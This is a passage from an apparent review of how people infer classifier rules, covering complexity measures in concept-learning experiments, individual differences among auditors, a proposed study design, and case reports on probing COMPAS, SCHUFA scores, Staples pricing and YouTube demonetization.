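Six rules can't separate measures that all put the same two at the ends. Feldman's experiment of 2000 covered 76 concepts, with pictures of "amoebas" that varied in properties such as shape, size and shading. Here too people learned from examples and did not query. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report how much of the variation in difficulty each measure explains:

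| Measure | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Feldman's description length, with a parity term | just over 50% |
| Algebraic complexity | about 50% |
| Structural invariance | about 42% |
| Mental-model count | 57% |

The parity term adds the assumption that a rule is easier to learn if it has fewer positive than negative instances. Feldman needed it because "a and b" and "a or b" are equally long, yet people learn "and" faster. The term accounted for almost 20 of the 50 points, leaving only about 30 for description length itself. The lengths of truly minimal formulas predicted difficulty much less well than the lengths of Feldman's formulas.

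Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, who proposed the mental-model count, claim only a slight advantage for it. With 76 concepts, a correlation that explains 57% of the variance has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 70%, which includes the figures for all the other measures. A direct test of the difference could be more decisive, because the measures share the same concepts. In their regression on both the mental-model count and algebraic complexity, each measure explained some variance that the other did not, so neither captures everything that makes a rule hard. The better of the two leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained.

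The ranking also changes with the data. Pape and colleagues compared their measure with Feldman's description length and a later measure of Vigo's, using results that Vigo collected from university students who learned to classify pictures of flasks. They grouped the rules by number of features and positive instances. Some groups contain only three or four rules, where almost any sensible measure fits well. The largest has 19 rules, with four features and four positive instances each:

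| Measure | Variance explained, 19 rules | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining uncertainty, best choice of features | 92% | 0.91 |
| Vigo's later measure | 85% | 0.86 |
| Feldman's description length | 69% | 0.79 |

These figures are much higher than those for Feldman's data, partly because all the rules in a group have the same number of features and positive instances. Description length did better than the uncertainty measure in several of the smaller groups, including the Shepard concepts, where it explained 97% of the variance, compared with 88% for the uncertainty measure.

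### Difficulty when people chose the inputs

Among these datasets, only the one from Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's switch experiment involved querying. Students chose the switch settings and then described which ones turned the light on. The length of the shortest formula did not predict which circuits they found difficult. The order of difficulty also seemed to differ from the order for pictures, and Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list the reason as an open question.

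The students found the rule "all on or all off" easy. Every theory was supposed to predict that it would be hard, but a plain count of mental models gives it only two, the same as "(a or c) and not b". The number of models might explain why the rule was easy just as well as the students' wording does.

The experiment could not have distinguished well between the measures. It had only nine rules, and with nine points a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The students also described most of the circuits correctly, which left less variation in difficulty to explain.

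### Exclusive or: finding, learning and building

Whether exclusive or is harder than "or" depends on the task. Someone who already knows the kind of rule needs n queries, one per feature, for either. Lee and Johnson-Laird cite experiments in which people learned exclusive or from examples more easily than "or", but the students in their own study had more trouble drawing a circuit for exclusive or.

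| Measure | a and b | a or b | Exactly one of a and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries, if the kind of rule is known | n | n | n |
| Positive instances | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feature mentions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Separate cases | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Structural complexity | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy tests | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Only the number of positive instances predicts the observed order of difficulty in learning, with "and" easiest, exclusive or next and "or" hardest. Lee and Johnson-Laird explain the order this way, but the explanation works only before any cases are merged. Once "a on, b on" and "a on, b off" merge into "a on", "or" has two cases, the same as exclusive or, and the mental-model count predicts no difference between them.

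Structural complexity matches the order of difficulty for building, in which exclusive or is the hardest. Feature mentions, average sensitivity and noisy tests also rank exclusive or hardest, but they tie "and" with "or", although the students found "or" harder to draw. A weakness of structural complexity is that adding an irrelevant feature can reverse its ranking of "or" and exclusive or. Adding a third switch that does nothing doubles the number of positive instances and raises the value for "or" to 2.53, while exclusive or stays at 2.00.

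The claim about learning is less certain than the claim about building. Type II is an exclusive or with one switch relabelled, and Pape and colleagues' review shows that how hard it is to learn depends on the learner, the pictures and the instructions.

Lee and Johnson-Laird's three-switch circuits allow another check on building:

| The light is on when | Solved, of 20 | Positive instances | Separate cases | Average sensitivity |
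| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three are on | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| a is on, and so is at least one of b and c | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| a is on, or b and c are both on | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Only a, only b, or all three are on | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Exactly one is on, only a and b are on, or all three are on | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2.25 |

Average sensitivity and the number of separate cases both follow the results closely, while the number of positive instances does not. The second circuit is the running example with one switch relabelled. The shortest formulas for it and for the circuits above and below it in the table each have three mentions, so description length does not account for the drop from 20 students to 11. The comparison covers only five circuits, and the two with high sensitivity also needed the most wires.

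### Inferring hidden processes

Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, tested 14 complexity measures on a task closer to forecasting. In their main experiment, 99 people online watched a sequence of 12 inputs (a or b), each followed by an output (x or y). They then predicted the outputs for 12 more inputs and described the rule. The computer drew the inputs at random, so people could not choose what to query. Unlike a classifier, most of the processes that produced the outputs had a memory, so the same input could produce different outputs at different times.

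Kendall and Oprea counted a person as having found the process if at least 11 of the 12 predictions were right, which a guesser would manage about 0.3% of the time. Across eight processes people succeeded 41% of the time. These are the four simplest:

| How the output is determined | Predicted correctly | Described correctly | Patterns to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It alternates whatever the input | 76% | 69% | 2 |
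| One input gives x, the other gives y | 64% | 56% | 2 |
| One input gives x, the other changes the last output | 35% | 20% | 3 |
| One input keeps the last output, the other changes it | 22% | 19% | 4 |

The process in the last row outputs the exclusive or of the new input and its previous output. Neither alone helps predict what comes next. People had great trouble with this process even though it needs to remember only its last output. Its extension with one more state was the hardest of the eight, at 5%.

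The last column shows partition complexity, Kendall and Oprea's term for the number of patterns in the data that someone must tell apart to make predictions. They give the counts for the second and fourth rows, and the others follow in the same way. Predicting the last process requires distinguishing four combinations of input and previous output. A related measure, sparsity complexity, counts the items one must attend to, which is one for the second row and two for the last. These two measures predicted difficulty best, with rank correlations above two thirds for both prediction and description. The number of states predicted it poorly, as did measures of how irregular the sequences looked.

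The 792 attempts covered only eight processes, which is few for comparing 14 measures, so the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Kendall and Oprea also chose a correlation that ignores ties, which favours measures with few distinct values. Still, their result fits with the other evidence that interactions are hard, and it comes from a task where participants didn't have to wire anything.

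In a second experiment, 101 people saw sequences that several processes could have produced. When their predictions clearly pointed to one process, it was the one with the lowest partition or sparsity complexity more than two thirds of the time, compared with less than one third if they had chosen at random. So a rule's complexity affects both whether people can find it and which wrong rule they are likely to adopt while several still fit the data. Before stopping, someone who can query could look for an input that the simplest and next simplest fitting rules would classify differently.

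### Reading a rule

Recovering a rule is of little use to an auditor if nobody can apply it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how people apply rules in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They gave participants the complete rule as a decision set, a list of if-then statements, and asked questions about it, so participants didn't have to work the rule out from queries or examples. Adding new intermediate concepts made the questions harder than adding length did.

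In the circuit example, the rule "the light is on if a is on and b is off, or if c is on and b is off" contains four feature mentions. Defining "powered" as "a or c" shortens it to "the light is on if it is powered and b is off". This version mentions each switch only once, but the reader has to work out whether the light is powered before using the main rule. In a longer rule that used "powered" many times, the definition would save a lot of space, and the rule would count as simpler when measured by feature mentions. Someone writing up a recovered rule for other people may still do better to leave it a little longer.

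## Differences between individual reasoners

Psychologists usually test complexity measures against averages, such as the share of people who get a rule right. But someone who relies on one auditor's account of a classifier needs to know which rules that auditor is likely to get wrong. A measure that predicts averages very well can still be useless for predicting one person's errors.

Suppose 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of people fail to work out four rules, and a complexity measure ranks the rules in that order. Its rank correlation with difficulty is a perfect 1. But most people solve even the hardest rule, so without information about a particular person, the best prediction for each rule is that they will solve it. These predictions are correct 83.75% of the time, and they don't use the complexity measure at all.

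People may also differ in which rules they find harder. If half of them solve rule X 90% of the time and rule Y 50% of the time, and the other half do the reverse, both rules have an average success rate of 70% and look equally hard, even though each person finds one harder than the other. Something like this could happen with the rule "all on or all off", which is easy for people who think of comparing the switches but may be harder for those who list the cases.

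Schmiedek et al. (2020) examine a related problem for mental abilities in general by comparing correlations across 100 people with correlations within each person over 100 days. Earlier studies of emotion had found that the two could differ considerably, but the question was still open for mental abilities. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2019), in *Predictive Modeling of Individual Human Cognition*, studied individual differences in reasoning about syllogisms (arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"). They scored theories of reasoning on each person's answers and compared them with simple baselines, such as always predicting the most common answer.

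### A difficulty threshold for each student

Kettner and colleagues applied the same approach to the 28 students who had flipped switches and described when the light came on. Each of their models combines a complexity measure with a threshold for each student, which they chose to best match that student's successes and failures. The model predicts that the student will correctly describe every circuit up to the threshold and fail on every circuit above it. The baseline predicts that every student will describe every circuit correctly.

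| Model | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Everyone is always right | 82.5% |
| Dependence | 83% |
| Minimal description length | 84.5% |
| Algebraic complexity | 85% |
| Positive instances | 85% |
| Positive instances, with direction | 85.5% |
| Mental-model count | 86.6% |
| Mental-model count, with direction | 87.6% |

"Direction" is whether a student described when the light was on or when it was off. For students who described when it was off, the last model counts the separate cases that leave the light off. This raised its accuracy by one percentage point, or only about two answers. The direction comes from the student's own description, so nobody could have used it to predict the answer in advance.

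Even the best model did not significantly beat the baseline (p = 0.15). Eight students made no errors, so the baseline was already perfect for them, and nine others made only one. Kettner and colleagues conclude that the data are too limited to distinguish between the models, though they see a slight advantage for mental models among the students who made more errors.

The text gives the number of scored circuits as nine, but the medians suggest eight. Seventeen of the 28 students made at most one error and only eight made none, so the median student made exactly one. For that student, the baseline is right on eight of nine circuits (88.9%) or seven of eight (87.5%), and the published median is 87.5%. The means don't settle the question, because neither 224 answers (28 × 8) nor 252 (28 × 9) reproduces all of them after rounding. Some answers may be missing. The calculations below assume eight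 circuits.

### Why a fitted threshold looks better than it is

Suppose a student works on eight circuits with mental-model counts of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and fails on one of the circuits with a count of 3 and on the circuit with a count of 4.

| The model predicts failure when the count is | Correct predictions, out of 8 |
| --- | --- |
| never (the baseline) | 6 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 or more | 7 |
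| 2 or more | 4 |
| 1 or more | 2 |

The best threshold predicts 7 out of 8 correctly, one more than the baseline. But a threshold above the hardest circuit gives the same predictions as the baseline, so the fitted model can never do worse than the baseline, whatever measure it uses.

The advantage can disappear when the model predicts answers it was not fitted to. For example, the same eight circuits can be split into two halves. The first half has counts of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the student fails only on the 3. The second has counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the student fails only on the 4. A threshold fitted to the first half predicts failure at 3 or more, so it is wrong about the 3 in the second half and scores 3 out of 4. A threshold fitted to the second half predicts failure only at 4, so it misses the failure in the first half and also scores 3 out of 4. The total is 6 out of 8, the same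 as the baseline.

Kettner and colleagues acknowledge that fitting and scoring on the same answers gives an optimistic estimate. They did it because the older correlations with average difficulty also used all the data. To see how optimistic the estimate is, one can work out how well a worthless measure would do. Suppose someone assigns the counts 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 to the eight circuits at random:

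- A student with one error gains a correct prediction if the failed circuit happens to get the 4, which has a probability of 1 in 8.
- A student with two errors gains 0.29 correct predictions on average.
- A student with three errors gains 0.5.

The 28 students had eight circuits each and made about 39 errors in total. Nine students made one error each, so the other 11 who made errors had about 30 between them. Random counts would therefore add at least six correct predictions out of 224, on average, and raise the accuracy from 82.5% to about 85%.

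That is as good as algebraic complexity and better than minimal description length or dependence. The mental-model count does better by three to five answers. The comparison is rough, because a measure with fewer distinct values has fewer possible thresholds, so it gains less by chance. But these results give no evidence that dependence, description length or algebraic complexity can predict which circuits a given student will miss, and only weak evidence that the mental-model count can.

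A different significance test would not have fixed this. Kettner and colleagues used a test that treats the two models' scores as if they came from different groups of people, which makes it less sensitive. But a test that compared the models student by student could easily have found a "significant" advantage for random counts, because the fitted model never scores worse than the baseline.

The threshold also assumes that each person has one fixed limit. Lee and Johnson-Laird point out that people may switch strategies, and a circuit that is too hard with one strategy may be manageable with another.

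### Strategies for using an explanation

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied the strategies people use to work out what a classifier will do. The classifiers were small neural networks that used six attributes to sort wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Participants read one of two explanations, either a list of factors to multiply the attributes by or a decision tree, and did not query the classifier themselves. They then had to predict the classifier's output for an item, or change one attribute of an item so that the output would flip.

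In a first study, 24 students thought aloud while they did this. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Strategy | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict | Approximate calculation | Multiplies the important attributes by their factors and adds up roughly |
| Predict | Feature attribution | Remembers which attributes push which way, without doing the sums |
| Predict | Tree traversal | Follows the tests in the tree from the top |
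| Change | Inverse calculation | Works out how far an attribute must move to reverse the total |
| Change | Inverse feature attribution | Moves an influential attribute until the output feels likely to flip |
| Change | Threshold crossing | Moves an attribute past a threshold in the tree |
| Change | Availability | Repeats a change from an earlier item |

People also differed in what they could remember once the explanation was gone. One student was confident that he knew all the factors, while another remembered only the first.

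In the main study, 340 people online did 40 trials of each task. Those who learned from a tree made correct predictions about mushrooms 78.7% of the time with the tree in view and 63.9% without it. For those who learned from factors, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. So an auditor who can apply a written rule may still do badly from memory, depending on the form of the rule. Ability probably varies more in the general population than in this sample, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations.

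To explain differences between people, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated user called CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model). For the prediction task, they fitted three numbers to each participant: how easily the person's memory fails, how noisy their reasoning is and how much they mind spending time. CoXAM learns to choose strategies with a high value, which is

V = P(correct) − γ · T,

where T is the expected time in seconds and γ is the cost of a second. Suppose one strategy is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while another is right 73% of the time and takes 9. For a patient person with γ = 0.005, the values are 0.695 and 0.685, so the slower strategy wins. For an impatient person with γ = 0.02, they are 0.53 and 0.55, and the faster one wins. Two people who understand an explanation equally well can therefore use it differently.

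Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and testing condition, CoXAM's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with people's average accuracy. For individual answers, the typical probability that CoXAM assigned to a person's choice was 58% to 62%, depending on the condition, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The researchers compared CoXAM with simple machine-learning models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a model's fit with a penalty for each fitted parameter. Lower scores are better. CoXAM scored between 48.8 and 54.1 and beat the alternatives in all but one comparison, but several of the alternatives did worse than a coin flip, which would score 55.5. A tougher baseline would give each person a fixed chance of matching the classifier. For someone who matches it on 28 of 40 trials, this baseline scores 52.6, which is within CoXAM's range. It is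 therefore unclear whether CoXAM captures much about an individual beyond how often they match the classifier.

The evidence on strategies in the main study is also indirect, because nobody thought aloud and the strategies were inferred from the fitted model. According to the model, for example, people who had seen a tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials in the second task. In the simulations, accuracy depended heavily on strategy. For wines, feature attribution was right 73.3% of the time and approximate calculation 48.1%, but for mushrooms approximate calculation did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. If the same is true of real people, someone's usual strategy could make one classifier easy for them and another hard, and a single threshold for each person would not capture this difference.

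Some psychologists who study category learning distinguish people who look for a rule from people who memorise examples, and find that each person's tendency is fairly stable from task to task. A memoriser can do as well as a rule-seeker when the input is three switches, but with 20 features a memoriser has no way to handle inputs that differ from all the memorised examples.

### Working memory, numeracy and need for cognition

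Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, may help explain who recovers rules well. *Whichever way you choose to categorize, working memory helps you learn* (2012) found that people with more working memory learned categories faster. Working memory predicted how well people used their chosen strategy, but not which strategy they chose. People with more working memory may do better because they can keep more candidate rules in mind at once.

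Psychologists have disagreed about whether more working memory helps people learn every kind of category. Some categories have a rule that is easy to put into words, while others require people to combine several dimensions in a way that is hard to describe. DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *When and how less is more*, defended their earlier claim that less working memory is sometimes better. A person who can handle complicated rules might keep trying them when a cruder approach would work. But Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues, in *Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks*, tested people on several tasks of each kind and concluded that the role of working memory does not differ between the two kinds.

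In *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, Little and Lewandowsky found that working memory matters more on harder items in reasoning tests. If the same is true of working out rules, the switch experiment was poorly suited to detecting individual differences, because most students found most of its circuits easy.

The evidence on numeracy is thinner. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports on 38 people who tried prototype systems for building predictive models. Those who scored higher on numeracy and on resisting intuitive but wrong answers found it easier to make sense of a system's output. No trait significantly predicted whether people felt able to explain how the system had produced the output, which is closer to knowing its rule. All these outcomes were self-ratings, which can be misleading, as in the admissions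 experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The analysis also selected traits and control variables by trying different combinations, which can easily produce a chance finding in a sample of 38.

In the study of 38 people, need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, grouped with traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness instead of with numeracy, and that group did not significantly predict any of the outcomes. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each, most of them with an AI's advice. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Cau and Spano suggest that differences found in simpler tasks may fade as the task becomes more complex. Their result has only a limited bearing on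 audits, because participants were deciding whether to accept a loan, not working out the AI's rule.

### How far this applies to querying

Nearly all these participants saw examples or explanations that someone else had chosen. In CoXAM's second task, people chose a new input but did not see the classifier's output for it. People who can query the classifier have more ways to differ, including which inputs they think of, how soon they stop and whether they test a rule they already believe.

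Working memory probably matters in querying too, since the Mastermind players wasted more guesses by missing what the answers implied than by choosing guesses poorly. But an auditor can write the answers down, which the students with the switches could not do. Notes might reduce the differences due to memory while leaving those due to strategy.

Experience with similar rules may matter more than any of these traits. In Huang's experiment, most of the software students who described the odd-sum function got it right, but few of the psychology students did. The two groups surely differed in other ways too, but no trait in the studies above was linked to a gap nearly as large. Asking potential auditors what kinds of systems they have worked on would therefore make more sense than giving them a personality test.

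### A dataset that could settle the question

Kettner and colleagues ask for data from many people and, above all, on many rules. The rules should be neither too easy nor too hard, and some should have more than three features. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) gives a good example of how to score models on such data. It uses an existing dataset on 108 concepts, 34 of them Boolean, and scores each model by the probability the model gives to people's judgments in learning sequences not used to fit it. But people in that dataset did not make queries, and predicting judgments in new sequences is a different task from predicting what one person will do next.

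A suitable experiment could have 200 people work on 40 rules each, in two sessions of 20. With five on/off features, each rule has 32 possible inputs, and a limit of 12 queries per rule would force people to choose which inputs to test. A pilot study could help pick rules that about 60% of people solve. The researchers would record every query, then ask each person to state the rule and predict the classifier's output for inputs they had not tried. They would fit each model to the data from the first session and score it on the data from the second.

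The models should have to beat a baseline that already knows how good each person is. A standard one is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a rule with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance of solving one with a difficulty of 2. A complexity measure may add nothing for rules that other people have already tried, because their results give the difficulty. The measure is useful if it improves predictions for rules that nobody has tried, so the second session should include some rules that appeared in nobody's first session. If adding a person's strategy or working memory improves those predictions further, people differ in more than overall ability.

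The larger sample would make small advantages detectable. When two models' predictions differ on 15% of answers, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.15/n), where n is the number of answers. With the 224 answers from the switch experiment, that is 2.6 percentage points, so a true advantage of 3 points would be hard to tell from chance. With 4,000 answers from the second session, it is 0.6 points. The real error would be somewhat larger, because answers from the same person or about the same rule are not independent.

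Two additions would make the results more relevant to auditing. Half of the participants could receive another person's queries and answers instead of choosing their own queries, which would separate skill at querying from skill at drawing conclusions. Letting half of each group take notes would show how much of the difference between people comes from memory.

The second session should also repeat some rules from the first, with the features renamed and the on and off values swapped so that people don't recognise them. If someone fails a rule in the first session but solves the disguised version in the second, the failure may have been due to an unlucky choice of queries or a lapse of attention. The more often this happens, the less accurately any measure could predict which rules a particular person will miss.

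## Case reports: classifiers probed in use

Experimenters can keep a rule fixed, list its features and make sure every answer follows the rule. Someone who probes a system in use has no such guarantees and often cannot choose the inputs either. In his Tow Center guide for journalists, Nicholas Diakopoulos suggests varying the inputs and watching the outputs until one has "a theory, or at least a story" of how the system works. He also tells reporters to interview designers and read documents, because these can reveal business rules and past changes. The outputs can reveal side effects that the designers would not have mentioned.

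| System | Source of the inputs | Number | Did anyone outside learn the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staples prices | Reporters simulated visitors | Not stated | No |
| Executives' trading plans | Official filings | Millions of forms | No |
| COMPAS risk score | Public records | Over 10,000 defendants | Only in outline |
| SCHUFA credit score, 2018 | Donated credit reports | About 2,000 | No |
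| YouTube advertising decisions | Creators uploaded test videos | About 15,300 words by hand and 14,000 by program | No |
| YouTube advertising decisions | Researchers monitored public videos | Over 354,000 | No |
| Google advertising keywords | Reporters submitted terms | 86 hate terms, 150 policy terms and variants | No |
| Twitter photo cropping | Users posted paired faces | No systematic count | The company tested its own model |

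### Simulated shoppers

In 2013, the *Wall Street Journal* investigated whether online shops charged different people different prices. As the Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce* recounts, the reporters used proxy servers to make their visits seem to come from different places, and built up browsing histories for several invented types of customer. At Staples, an office-supply chain, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the pricing pattern.

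The output here is a price, but the problem is the same as with a classifier that sorts visitors into "high price" and "low price". The reporters chose the inputs but could not change one feature at a time. Moving a simulated visitor to another town changes the distance to the rival's store, the distance to the nearest Staples, the local income and other features of the place. So a rule based on distance to the rival's store might predict most prices even if Staples used something else that varies with that distance. It is unclear from the account how the reporters calculated the 90%, or whether Staples confirmed the rule.

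Shops also run A/B tests, in which they show some visitors a different version of the site. If a shop gives a random 10% of visitors a different price, two identical visits will produce different prices 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A reporter who sees different prices in a matched pair therefore needs to know how often identical visits differ before attributing the difference to the feature that changed. Diakopoulos suggests submitting all the inputs at once if the system changes quickly, which helps with changes over time but not with random assignment.

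### Inputs that nobody can list

The *Journal* could not control the inputs when it investigated executives' trading plans. Executives can arrange in advance to trade under set conditions, to avoid accusations of using inside information. The reporters wanted to know whether some plans took advantage of market timing. According to the Tow Center's *Executive Stock Trading Plans*, the reporters collected millions of the forms that executives file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after a trade.

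The forms gave the time and price of each trade but not the plan that triggered it. The trigger might be a date, a share price, a competitor's announcement or something no reporter would think of. Even millions of forms may provide little evidence about any one plan, because each executive's plan can have a different rule and may have produced only a few trades.

A reporter who has only filings must guess which inputs to investigate, and testing many of them produces false positives. If the reporter tests 100 irrelevant inputs against one plan's trades, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about five will appear to matter. A reporter who could query the plan could vary those five and see whether it still traded, but with filings alone, the best check is whether the same inputs predict later trades.

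### COMPAS and the shape of the age effect

The best-known dispute over a deployed system's rule, about COMPAS, also relies on records. US courts use this commercial program to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The scores predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time.

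That figure measures accuracy, so it is little help in working out the rule. ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that Black defendants received higher scores even after controlling for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that this regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. If the score falls steeply in youth and then levels off, a straight line underestimates it for the youngest defendants. If one racial group is also younger on average, the regression may attribute that shortfall to race.

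Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had published the general form of the rule. COMPAS collects 137 variables, combines some of them into subscales such as "history of violence", then adds up the weighted subscales and two age terms. The weights are secret. Rudin and colleagues could compute 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind the five subscales that feed the two recidivism scores, and had none of the 22 on work, education and substance use.

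They got around the missing items with an assumption. At most ages, some defendants should have no earlier arrests and the lowest possible value on every subscale. Those people should have the lowest scores for their age, and only age should separate one from another. If the score depended on age in a straight line, as the documentation indicated, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age would be straight. It was curved. From about 100 people near that edge, Rudin and colleagues estimated how much age contributes to the general score before COMPAS converts it to the 1-to-10 scale:

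| Age | Estimated contribution | Change over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | −1.30 | |
| 30 | −1.86 | −0.56 |
| 40 | −2.24 | −0.38 |
| 50 | −2.56 | −0.32 |
| 60 | −2.80 | −0.24 |

They then subtracted this estimate from everyone's score and tried to predict the rest. Adding race to the predictors reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

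This is a good reason to distrust the original regression, but weaker evidence about COMPAS. The models predicted the remaining part of the score poorly with or without race, and more than half of the relevant items were missing. Rudin and colleagues expected the missing items to be closely related to race. If so, adding race should have noticeably improved the predictions. It didn't, but their expectation is a guess, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

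An auditor with black-box access could have settled the argument about age with three queries. They could have submitted invented defendants aged 20, 30 and 40, each with no earlier arrests and otherwise identical answers, and checked whether the raw score fell by the same amount from 20 to 30 as from 30 to 40.

The inputs on file may also differ from the ones somebody typed in. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal histories and very low scores, and suspected data-entry errors. With a 1% error rate and 137 independent answers, about 75% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). Rudin and colleagues overstate this a little when they suggest that such a rate could put several mistakes on almost every questionnaire. Even so, anyone who infers the rule from such records is fitting it partly to typing errors.

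### Donated credit reports

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, has data on about 68 million people. Two campaign groups, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, started OpenSCHUFA in 2018 to work out how SCHUFA calculated credit scores. They asked people to request their own credit reports and donate them. People sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests, but the project received only about 3,000 reports (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2018).

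Some of the losses had mundane causes. CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019), by Diakopoulos, explains that the reports arrived on paper weeks later and people had to photograph and upload them. To protect donors' privacy, the project had not collected email addresses, so it couldn't remind anyone.

Journalists from *Spiegel Online* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. Older people, women and people who seldom moved tended to have better scores. SCHUFA also had several versions of its score in use at once, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10%. Two people with identical records could get different scores if their banks had bought different versions.

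The project didn't recover the formula. The Open Knowledge Foundation said it could not tell from the data exactly how each factor affected the score, or whether SCHUFA counted the factors separately or in combination. Nobody could submit an invented profile that differed from a real person's only in age. The donors were also volunteers, and people with surprising scores may have been more eager to take part.

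Some people with no record of debts or defaults had poor scores. This alone doesn't show an error, because a score that predicts future defaults can reasonably use other information. The foundation went too far in taking it as a sign that the scoring procedure was broken. A stronger complaint was that SCHUFA had no more than three pieces of data on almost a quarter of the people in the dataset.

### After SCHUFA published a rule

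SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 and disclosed how it works. It describes the score as the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. The law firm PwC Legal reports that these criteria replace about 250 data points. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, notes that people can calculate their own score. One criterion covers missed payments and similar problems. Someone with none gets 264 points for it, while someone who has resolved one gets 100 at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two years.

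Because the new rule adds the criteria together, anyone with the list can work out the effect of a change without any queries. But no one can use the new rule to confirm what the journalists inferred about the old one, because it is a different model.

Even after publication, not everyone knows which rule applies to them. According to an undated page on SCHUFA's website, about 25% of its business customers were using the new score, and about 50% were expected to be using it by the end of 2026. A person can therefore calculate the published score correctly and still lose a contract because the business used a different score.

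People who can see the rule don't always feel they understand it. The German consumer federation vzbv collected complaints from March to May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but scored only 695. Others asked why their scores had fallen and received only general explanations. vzbv selected striking cases and warns that they can't show how common such problems are.

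Many of the complaints are about what the score rewards, not how to calculate it. One person objected to points for the age of one's oldest credit card, which younger people cannot have held for long. The consumer-finance publisher Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA says age, origin, sex and name are not criteria. Even if that is true, the score can depend indirectly on age, so an auditor would still want to compare outcomes across age groups.

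### Testing YouTube's advertising decisions

YouTube shares advertising revenue with people who make videos, but software can classify a video as unsuitable for most advertisers and "demonetize" it. In 2019, three people tested which words in a title triggered this. One tested 15,296 words by hand in five weeks (The Verge, *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds*; Boing Boing, *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said*, 2019). Another tested 14,000 words with a program over the following two weeks.

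The test videos lasted one or two seconds and contained nothing else that could trigger demonetization. The testers also replaced words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in titles that YouTube had rejected with words such as "happy", and the video became acceptable every time. These matched pairs are good evidence that the words could change the decision.

YouTube replied that it had no list of LGBTQ words that triggered demonetization. The testers' finding and YouTube's reply can both be true, because a classifier trained on past decisions can respond to a word that nobody put on a list. The testers thought this had happened. By querying a system, testers can learn that a word changes the output, but not how the system is built.

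The testers also inferred that the software gives each video a score from 0 to 1 and rejects those above a threshold, giving 0.35 as an example. Their tests can't establish those numbers, because a score from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 35 would produce the same decisions, as would any other rescaling that kept the order of the videos.

Testing words one at a time also misses combinations. The 15,296 words form about 117 million pairs, which would take around 700 years to test at the manual tester's pace of roughly 450 a day. The classifier could also have changed during the tests. According to The Independent, one of the testers said it was very hard to tell how often YouTube retrained it.

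### A larger study with the opposite answer

In *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, Dunna, Keith and colleagues studied the same system in 2020 without uploading anything. They monitored more than 354,000 videos, many from controversial channels, and inferred each video's status from whether its page contained code for showing advertisements. During the study, 1,810 videos, about 0.5%, lost their advertising, and 484 of those later regained it. Words in the titles did not explain the decisions, and the researchers took this as evidence against a keyword blocklist.

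This doesn't refute the creators' tests, because the two groups looked at different decisions. YouTube makes its first decision within an hour of upload. A creator can keep the video unlisted until then and, if the title fails, reword it before the public sees the video. Dunna and colleagues could observe only public videos, so they would have missed the kind of rejection that the testers had provoked.

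They also found no sign that YouTube demonetized LGBTQ videos more often, but they had only 740 of them. At the overall rate of 0.5%, about four of those would lose their advertising. If the true rate for LGBTQ videos were twice as high, we would expect only about four more, and chance could easily hide that difference.

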